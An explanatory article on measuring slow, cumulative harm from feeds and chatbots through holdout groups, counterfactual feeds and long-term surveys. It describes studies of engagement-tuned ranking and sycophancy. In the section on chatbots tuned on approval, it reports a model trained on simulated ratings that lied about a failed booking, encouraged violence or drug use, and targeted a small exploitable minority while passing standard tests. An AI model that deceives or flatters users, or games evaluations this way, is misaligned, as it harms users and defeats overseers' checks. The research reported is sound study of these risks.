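# Detecting slow harm from recommender systems and chatbots with holdouts, counterfactual feeds and panel surveys

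## What slow harm is and why it needs a comparison

A product does slow harm when it leaves its users worse off than a stated alternative would have, and the gap grows with continued use but by too little each week for a user to notice. The concern centres on two kinds of software that many people use daily for years, chatbots and the recommender systems behind social media feeds. The outcomes at stake include loneliness, mood, sleep, skills and the accuracy of beliefs. Researchers look for slow harm by keeping some users on an older version of a product, reordering feeds, paying people to stop using a product for some weeks, and surveying the same people repeatedly. With every method, the hard part is finding out how those people would have fared otherwise.

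### Feeds, chatbots and product tests

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or other items a user sees. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divide its work into four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks candidates from a pool that can run to billions, gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment, and then adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition. In a traditional design the score is a weighted sum of predictions:

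score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that the user will take that action, and each w is a weight the platform chooses. Clicks, likes, shares, watch time and return visits are all forms of engagement. Platforms funded by advertising have a strong reason to maximise engagement, because more time on the platform means more revenue. One of the harms Moehring and colleagues list is usage that adds up to compulsive habits, lost sleep or lower well-being, which can happen even when no single item is objectionable.

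A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then tune the model on human feedback. Usually, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its replies highly. The raters judge each reply as they read it, so their choices don't measure how a year of such replies affects someone. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Long-term Measurements* that safety work on language models has concentrated on risks visible at a single point in time.

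Before changing an online product, a company commonly runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B and compares the two groups, usually for days or weeks. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes the purpose as making sure that a change does not worsen users' experience, typically measured by engagement and retention. An A/B test is a sound comparison, but it is short and often measures something other than how users are doing.

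### One user, two possible outcomes

Take one user and one outcome, say her loneliness score after a year. Write Y(1) for the score if she uses the product during that year and Y(0) for the score if she does not. The effect of the product on her is

Y(1) − Y(0).

She lives through only one of the two years. If she uses the product, Y(0) never happens, so no amount of data about her will reveal it. Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" (quoted in Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). Comparing her with someone who chose not to use the product does not solve it, because lonely people may be more likely to take up chatbots.

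Random assignment lets a researcher estimate the average effect, but not the effect on her. Suppose four users would score 2, 4, 5 and 5 without the product and 3, 4, 5 and 6 with it, so the true average effect is +0.5. A researcher who randomly picks two of them to receive the product can make six different draws, in which the difference between the group means is −1.5, −0.5, 0, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.5. Any one draw can be far off, but the six differences average exactly 0.5, which is why statisticians call the estimate unbiased. With thousands of users in each group, most of the possible estimates are close to the true value. This reasoning assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which Athey and Imbens call unrealistic in many settings.

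An average can also hide harm to some of the people who use the product. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first of two treatments cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but 10% of all patients would recover untreated and are killed by the second treatment.

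Even a perfect experiment cannot count such people exactly, as Kallus proves for all but degenerate cases, but it can set limits on their number. Say that 85% of users are doing well under both the old and the new version of a feed. The share whom the change harmed could be anything from 0 to 15%. Now split the users into equal numbers of teenagers, among whom the share doing well fell from 90% to 80%, and adults, among whom it rose from 80% to 90%. At least a tenth of the teenagers must have lost out, so the range for all users narrows to between 5% and 15%, with an average effect of zero throughout. (The feed figures are invented; the method is Kallus's.)

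### A year of loneliness in numbers

Comparing users' loneliness before and after they use a chatbot can get the direction of its effect wrong. Suppose a survey measures loneliness on a scale where higher means lonelier, and a chatbot's users average 4.0 in January and 4.3 in December. If the same people would have reached 4.4 without the chatbot, perhaps because it was a bad year, then its effect was −0.1, a small benefit. Similarly, a company could report that its users became less lonely when they would have improved more without the product.

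| Invented case | January | December, with product | December, without product | Change over the year | Effect of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness rises | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 (benefit) |
| Loneliness falls | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 (harm) |
| Nothing moves | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0 | +0.1 (harm) |

The bottom row is probably the hardest to catch, because there is no change for anyone to explain.

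Researchers usually give such effects in standard deviations (SD) so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. If the SD of the loneliness scores is 1.0 point, an effect of 0.1 points is 0.1 SD, a tenth of the usual spread between people. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) discuss a review of 38 studies in which the smallest important change was mostly near 0.5 SD, which they interpret as closer to the limit of what people can detect. They stress that such figures vary with the question and the patient's starting point, and cite studies in which patients needed a larger change to feel worse than to feel better. App users may differ from patients, but a loss of 0.1 SD over twelve months looks well below what one person would notice. The loss may also be uneven, since 0.5 SD for one user in five and nothing for the others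 gives the same average.

A two-week test is unlikely to detect an effect like this. If the harm builds up evenly over the year, it reaches only about 0.004 SD after two weeks. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,600 people per group if the effect is 0.1 SD, and about a million if it is 0.004 SD.

A delinquency programme from the 1930s and 1940s shows how wrong participants can be about whether a programme helped them. According to Northeastern University's history page for the project, *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, researchers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy would get a counsellor, outings, tutoring and home visits. The help lasted five and a half years on average. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on offending. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the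 men some thirty years after the programme ended, the treated group had done better on no outcome and worse on several: they were more likely to have died before 35, to show symptoms of alcoholism and to suffer from stress-related disorders. Yet McCord's *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978) reported that the men's own evaluations suggested the programme had helped them. People can sincerely approve of something that harmed them, even decades later, and early null results on one outcome can miss harm that later appears on others. Counselling is very different from a feed, though, so the case can't be used to estimate the size of any effect online.

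In long experiments, some people leave their assigned group. Suppose 1,000 people agree to give up a feed for a month and 250 drift back. If those 250 are the ones who missed it most, dropping them from the analysis makes quitting look better than it was. An intention-to-treat analysis therefore keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, give a hospital example in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched between two forms of breathing support, some because they were getting worse. Excluding such patients would leave a healthier group and overstate the treatment's benefit. But including people who didn't stick to their assignment dilutes the measured effect. If quitting improves mood by 0.2 SD in the 750 who manage it and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.15 SD.

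### Compared with what

"Without the product" is one possible comparison, but the definition of harm does not determine which comparison to use. Richens and colleagues start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a default action that the analyst has to name, such as a placebo when judging what a drug did or standard care when judging whether a doctor was negligent. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds the condition that the person must also end up below some default level of well-being. On that stricter view, a ranking change that makes a contented user slightly less contented may do no harm. The looser definition is easier to use for measurement, because an experiment can estimate a difference in well-being but not the level a user should have by default.

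A feed or chatbot can be compared with at least four alternatives. In the table, users of the current version again average 4.3 on the loneliness scale, and the other scores are invented to show that the answers from all four comparisons can be true at once.

| Alternative | Question it answers | Loneliness under the alternative | Effect of the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product, and nothing in its place | Does the product do anything for people who have no substitute? | 4.4 | −0.1 (benefit) |
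| Last year's version | Did a year of changes help or hurt? | 4.2 | +0.1 (harm) |
| Another ranking rule or reply policy | Could the company do better with a design it could ship today? | 4.1 | +0.2 (harm) |
| Whatever users would do instead | Are people better off for having adopted it? | 4.3 | 0 |

Companies can approximate the comparison with last year's version by keeping holdout groups, which are randomly chosen users who don't receive product changes for a long period. A trial that takes the product away and lets people fill the time as they like comes closest to the comparison in the bottom row.

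In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a mid-2026 essay, the researcher Ben Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with, which can change whether the effect is harmful or beneficial as well as how large it is. His leading example is a *Science* study of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Chatbots in that study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were largely advice columnists and anonymous strangers on Reddit, who might well be less flattering than a spouse.

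A chatbot's effect on a user depends on what she would otherwise have done. In one experiment that Tappin describes, fifteen minutes with GPT-3, an early language model, lowered loneliness, while fifteen minutes alone with one's thoughts did not. Fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger helped about as much as the chatbot. A friend might relieve loneliness more but give less honest advice. The study included no group that talked to friends, so it lacks the comparison that matters most to many users. If the user wanted facts and would otherwise have used a search engine, the chatbot probably makes no difference to her accuracy. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT and people who searched the web ended up about equally accurate, and both did better than people who looked nothing up.

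These experiments support Tappin's point about comparisons, but they do not measure slow harm, since most tested older models and the loneliness experiments lasted from fifteen minutes to a week. Tappin also notes that the loneliness study dropped some participants based on questions asked after the treatment, which can bias the result.

Tappin argues that the only correct way to measure the effect of chatbot use on individuals and society is to compare it with what people would have been doing otherwise. That seems right for judging adoption, but a company deciding whether to ship an update needs to compare the new version with the old one. A chatbot can be better for someone than an evening alone and still be worse than the version it replaced. Tappin accepts that other goals call for other comparisons, and the *Science* study did measure the difference between a more and a less sycophantic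 chatbot. The comparison is also unclear in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause significant harm. Tappin could find no statement in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

### Change in the system, the user and the world

Even with the alternative fixed, a score can drift over a year for three reasons. The system can change, as when a company gives shares more weight in its ranking formula or replaces the model behind a chatbot. The user can change, as when someone who has let a chatbot do her writing for a year finds it harder to write unaided. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar findings on navigation skills among people who rely on GPS. The world can change, as when an employer closes and half a town is out of work.

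Repeated surveys of users alone cannot separate these. A randomised comparison removes the effect of job losses from the estimate, because they fall on both groups alike. It does not remove the effects of wider changes that the product itself causes. Tappin gives the example of a friend whom the user would once have called, but who is now busy with his own chatbot. Taking the chatbot away from one user for a month does not make that friend available again. The trial therefore measures what she loses by giving up the chatbot while other people still use theirs. It cannot show how lonely she would be in a world without chatbots.

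## How engagement can rise while users are worse off

Many people say they regret the time they spend on social media, yet they keep going back. A company that treats their return as proof of satisfaction may be misreading them. The argument runs like this:

1. Companies tune recommender systems to predicted actions, such as clicks, replies and watch time.
2. People take some of those actions on impulse.
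3. What people do on impulse can differ from what they would choose on reflection.
4. A system that gets better at producing the actions can therefore get worse at giving people what they would choose.

There is good evidence that companies tune feeds to users' predicted actions. The gap between what users do on impulse and what they would prefer on reflection depends on the action and the kind of post, and this tuning widens the gap only under some conditions.

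### What companies tune feeds to

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

Platforms do more than maximise engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, though their formulas often contain hundreds of other terms. Besides running short A/B tests, platforms set team goals that typically cover six to twelve months, and company-wide goals for figures such as revenue and retention (how often users choose to come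 back). A platform can therefore reject a formula that gets more clicks in favour of one that brings more people back the next month, if it runs the test long enough to measure the difference.

### Impulse and considered preference

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 to find out whether people want the posts that Twitter's ranking shows them. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, saying what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

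| Rating | Ranked posts compared with chronological posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 SD |

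Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones. This is evidence of a gap between engagement and what users want for political posts, but hardly any evidence of one for other posts. The −0.18 SD is relative to the spread in ratings of posts, so it is not comparable with a change of the same size on a loneliness scale.

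Milli and colleagues then built a counterfactual feed for each person from the ten posts, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranking and made readers happier. However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of posts without such hostility greatly reduced it without filtering out the other side's posts.

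The audit covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the feelings last. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

A later audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence of considered preference than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They compared each user's stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values a language model identified in the posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15).

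People's own likes and reposts also matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the data on personal engagement came from only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the ranking again ran against Democrats' values but matched Republicans' values very slightly.

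### A model of the divided user

Optimisation can widen a gap between impulse and reflection, though it doesn't always. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how it can do so even at a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

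The user in their model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive self carries her straight on to the next one. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as value. An item is worth v to it on average and costs W in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when the impulsive self loses interest. On an average visit,

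items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The terms with q cover the part of the visit she wants, and the terms with p cover the part where she is stuck. If the net value would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she doesn't open the app.

With the invented values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas give a visit of 10 items when she feels no impulsive pull. She gains 0.5 from each, so the visit is worth 5. If the company finds content with p = 0.75, she sees three more items on average and loses 1 on each of those, so her visits are 30% longer and worth 60% less. The last column of the table covers content that also becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p.

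| Impulsive pull (p) | Items per visit | Net value, only the pull rises | Net value, items also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

When the items also improve, engagement is a good guide to users' welfare at first but later becomes a bad one. In both cases, the company sees engagement grow steadily until the user abruptly quits.

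The company could also have reached 13 items by finding posts that held her considered interest for longer, raising q to about 0.923 and leaving p at zero. The visit would then be worth 6.5 instead of 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to determine which kind of content it has found, however much data it collects.

The user in this model never does worse than she would by staying away, because she predicts her own behaviour correctly. She loses only the difference between this feed and a better one. The model can produce slow harm relative to not using the product only if we also assume that she misjudges what her visits are worth. At p = 0.9, a user who misjudged them would see 19 items per visit and be 4 worse off each time.

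### Other signals and retention

If the reflective self decides whether to come back, retention should reveal problems that session length does not. Cunningham and colleagues report two experiments that fit this. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook did the reverse, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the version that had less activity in the long run.

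Companies can also ask a small random sample of users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the ranking formula alongside P(click) and P(like). The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation in those answers. The wording of the question also matters, because people may say that almost any post they finish was worth their time.

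Several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Much of their other evidence comes from leaked documents or from participants describing work at their own companies. Retention also measures only use, and people can return to a feed every day for years while losing sleep because of it.

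### Where engagement is a fair guide

Engagement often tracks value. People's likes and reposts fit their values in Epstein and colleagues' data, and Milli and colleagues' participants wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall. When platforms kept some users on roughly chronological feeds, those users spent much less time on the platforms and came back less often, and the difference lasted for months or years. At Twitter, such a group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and the rate of marginally abusive posts in its feed was about 8% higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite research from 2022 showing that only 1% to 10% of Twitter users had turned the ranked feed off.

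Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Time spent is the measure in dispute. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also included quality terms, so we can't attribute all of their advantage to predicted engagement. Few people change a default, whatever they prefer. An internal Meta document from 2021 reports that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

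Returning to a feed for years is better evidence of its value than clicking on it, because a person who kept regretting her visits would have many chances to stop. If a feed leaves most of its long-term users worse off than having no feed, they must either misjudge its effects, as the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study apparently misjudged the effects of their program, or have some other reason to stay, such as friends who use it. Both are possible, but impulsive clicks don't establish either one.

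### When the system changes what users want

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed, but a recommender system can change them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) consider a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its users, or by making recommendations that change who uses it or what they like, so that their clicks become easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. They call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden as long as the system doesn't act on it, and they warn that a change in the training method can make the system start to do so.

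*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) used a simulation to compare a recommender trained in the ordinary way with one penalised for shifting users' preferences. It scored both by three standards.

| Users' preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those they ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
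| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

In a satisfaction survey at the end, users judge the recommendations by the preferences they have by then. The unpenalised system would score best in that survey, even though its recommendations were worth roughly nothing by its users' original preferences. The users were simulated, so the figures don't show how large such shifts are on a real platform.

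Even with random assignment, if one group comes to like feed A and the other comes to like feed B, the two groups answer the same survey question by different standards. The preferences people started with aren't always the right standard either, since someone who has learned to enjoy jazz isn't worse off for it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring outcomes that depend less on taste, such as hours of sleep or scores on a knowledge test. They can also ask people at the start what they want from the product and check later whether they got it.

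### Chatbots tuned on approval

A developer that tunes a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings faces a similar problem. A rating is more deliberate than a click, but the user usually gives it before knowing how the advice will turn out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings. Other language models played the users.

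Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to get good ratings. In one setting, the tool it used to book a ticket returned an error. Simulated users could not see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use when users wanted encouragement.

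In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Harm this concentrated would be hard to detect from average outcomes. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by 0.5 SD and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 SD, and a trial would need about 160,000 people per group to detect it.

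Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training material, had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, and they designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. They concede that one setting, in which a user's good experience with a harmful choice improves her later ratings, is unrealistic, but they argue that only a small minority of real users would need to give ratings of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how often it does.

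This became a practical problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. Two papers from 2026 examine parts of the mechanism using real ratings and models closer to those in use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tests whether people prefer replies that agree with them, using a language model to grade replies in three sets of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two replies, the more agreeable reply won 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20%; the rest were ties. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew from 9 to 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the gap for such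 claims was −2 points, meaning the less agreeable reply won slightly more often. How strongly ratings favour flattery therefore depends heavily on who gives them and what they are asked to judge. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to thumbs-up ratings from a product's own users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a chatbot can become more sycophantic without new training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A chatbot that stores more about a user each month might therefore gradually agree with her more, even if its developer changes nothing. However, the researchers graded single replies and did not follow anyone over time.

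In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Such models are trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after the imitation stage was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

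This weakens the case that fixing the ratings alone would get rid of sycophancy. It is consistent with the findings of Williams and colleagues, who studied repeated retraining on exploitable ratings from a chatbot's own users, while Yang and colleagues studied a single pass through standard preference data. Outsiders would need a copy of the model from every stage of training to run the same check on a commercial chatbot, and the companies behind the most widely used ones don't release those copies.

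## How holdout groups work and what published ones have found

A company that updates its feed every week usually tests each update against the previous version. To find out what a year of updates has done, it can keep a holdout group on last year's version and compare that group with the production group, the people who get the current version. Both groups live through the same year, so the difference between them is an estimate of what the updates did.

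Many platforms keep holdout groups, some for years, but Moehring and colleagues report that the companies don't disclose most of these experiments. Google, Twitter and Facebook have each published a long experiment of this general kind, but none of them designed it to track users' mental health.

### A holdout from January to December

A hypothetical video app has 100 million users, and its owner wants to know at the end of the year how that year's updates affected them. On 1 January, the company picks 1% of users at random. It can do this by running each user's ID through a hash function, which converts the ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. Users whose numbers fall in the lowest hundredth of the range join the holdout and stay in it every time they log in. Nobody volunteers, and most people in such groups never find out, so the group isn't skewed toward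 people who dislike change.

The company then keeps this group's ranking weights, rules for picking candidate videos and screen layout as they were on 1 January, while the other 99 million users get each update as it ships. It still needs to retrain the click-prediction models on new data. Otherwise the old version gets worse as its data goes out of date, which makes the new version look better by comparison.

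Moehring and colleagues would allow one exception to the freeze. The company may give a change to both groups if it is made specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, for example to stop the feed from aggravating eating disorders, and not to raise engagement or revenue. Withholding such a fix from a million people for the sake of a measurement would be hard to justify. But because both groups have the fix, the company can't use the holdout to learn whether it worked.

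During the year, the company uses its logs to measure retention in both groups, such as the share of people who still open the app daily after one, six and twelve months. It asks people about their satisfaction and their good and bad experiences in surveys or interviews. It also needs measures of harm. Some of these, such as well-being, require a questionnaire, but others, such as heavy use at night or during school hours, are already in the logs.

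In December, the company compares everyone it assigned to the holdout with everyone it left in production, including people who have since quit. Suppose 62% of the production group still open the app daily, against 61% of the holdout, but the production group scores 0.03 SD lower on a well-being questionnaire. That would mean the year's updates slightly increased daily use and slightly lowered average well-being. The company wouldn't know which update was responsible, but it could narrow this down by removing the most likely ones for some users. After the comparison, it moves the holdout group to the current version and draws a new group for the next year.

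### Holdouts and other product tests

Companies run several kinds of test similar to this one. The smaller group gets something different in each, so each test measures a different effect.

| Design | What the smaller group gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | The current product plus one new change, usually for days or weeks | Should the company ship this change? |
| Reverse test | The current product minus a change that has already shipped | What happens if the company takes it away again? |
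| Single-feature holdout | The current product minus one feature, for months or years | What does this feature do in the long run? |
| Holdout from all updates | The product as it was on a fixed date | What have all the changes since then done together? |

An ordinary A/B test can show the opposite of a change's long-term effect because people take time to react. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they have to, and more of them abandon the search engine only later.

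A reverse test can miss harm that continues after a feature is removed. Suppose a video app introduced autoplay two years ago, and some users have since got used to falling asleep in front of it. If the company now turns autoplay off for a random group, users in that group who formed the habit may keep it, and their sleep may not improve for a long time. If the company had withheld autoplay from a random group from the start, it could compare the sleep of users who had autoplay with that of users who never did.

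The Twitter and Facebook groups described below are single-feature holdouts. The rest of each product kept changing for these users, so the results reflect the effects of ranking and advertising, not those of a year of updates. Google's experiments were long A/B tests with an extra stage at the end to separate changes in the users from changes in the system.

### Google: do people learn to ignore ads?

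People who keep seeing irrelevant ads may learn to stop looking at ads at all. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured this effect while working in Google's search ads group, and describe their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). They call the effect ads blindness, and the opposite, in which good ads make people more willing to click, ads sightedness.

Running an A/B test for longer does not isolate the learning effect. In an invented example, version A gets 100 ad clicks per 1,000 searches, and version B, which shows more ads, gets 120 on its first day and 105 three months later. Users may have learned to ignore ads, but the extra ads may also be less attractive at that time of year, or another update may have interfered with them. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model, because many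 factors could be responsible and it is hard to predict which ones interact with the version under test. Even if a model could be built, its conclusions would depend heavily on its assumptions, because the learning effect is fairly small.

Their solution was to add a post-period, in which both groups get the same version again. Suppose everyone now sees version A, and the people who had it all along click 100 times while those who had version B click 88 times. The gap must come from how three months of different versions changed the users, because the ads on the page no longer differ between the groups. Comparing the groups before the experiment, when they should behave alike, checks that the random assignment worked.

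With a post-period alone, the researchers would have waited months for any result, so they ran a second experiment alongside the first. Every day, they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool that normally got version A, gave it version B for that day only, and compared it with the people who had been on version B from the start. In the example, the newcomers would click 120 times and the long-term group 105 times on the same day, with the same ads, so the learning effect on that day is −15 clicks.

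Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The researchers could describe the path reasonably well with a simple curve,

change after t days = L · (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the final change, which differed between the ten cases, and k is the speed of learning, which they took to be the same for all. If k really is stable, a company can estimate the final effect before users have finished learning.

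Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the size of the final effect depended mainly on quality. People became more willing to click after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after poor ones. The team used this to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures, which act as surrogates, or stand-ins for a later outcome. The model was based on few observations, because each one required a study of about three months, and it didn't work well for changes to the look of the page.

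As a result, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, though a short A/B test might have supported showing more. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

The main doubt about the measurements is that Google tracked cookies (small files that identify a browser) rather than people. People who delete their cookies drop out of the study, so the remaining sample may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that this bias would not explain why ad quality predicts the effect so reliably, and that stronger treatments had stronger effects. This is a good answer, though the evidence comes from the company's own account.

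Ad clicks don't measure well-being, but the same design would be useful for studying it. After a year, a platform could survey both groups, move the holdout group to the current feed, and survey everyone again a few days later. If a gap in mood had disappeared by then, the feed was probably affecting people only while they were using it. A gap that remained would suggest that a year of using different feeds had changed the people themselves. The second survey would have to come soon after the switch, because the former holdout users would also begin to adapt to the current feed.

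### Twitter: four years without a ranked timeline

When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Twitter also assigned some new accounts to this group, and each account stayed in its group permanently. By 2020, the group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

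Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a random 4% of accounts on the ranked timeline. They wanted to know whose posts the ranking spread further. They counted a post as seen once at least half of it had been on screen for half a second, and calculated

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1.

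If a party's posts reach 2% of the ranked group and 1% of the chronological group, their amplification is 100%.

The researchers applied this to posts that members of seven national legislatures wrote between April and August 2020. The ranking amplified every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. Among individual politicians, amplification had no significant association with party. The party and individual results can differ because politicians in the same party share much of their audience.

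People in the ranked group could switch to seeing the newest posts first, but Huszár and colleagues still counted them in that group. This intention-to-treat approach probably makes the measured differences smaller. Interference probably does too, because users in the chronological group saw posts that others had found in the ranked timeline and shared. Algorithms also still affected what the chronological group saw, through personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

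Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment partly shaped the ranked timeline of 2020. The figures therefore apply to the timeline as it was in those months, not to a fixed treatment lasting four years.

Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw but did not ask how it affected them, although Twitter had a large group who had gone four years without the ranked timeline. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues asked readers about their feelings, but only at a single moment. A survey of Twitter's two existing groups could have tested whether years of ranked posts left people angrier or more anxious than years of chronological ones.

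### Facebook: nine years without ads

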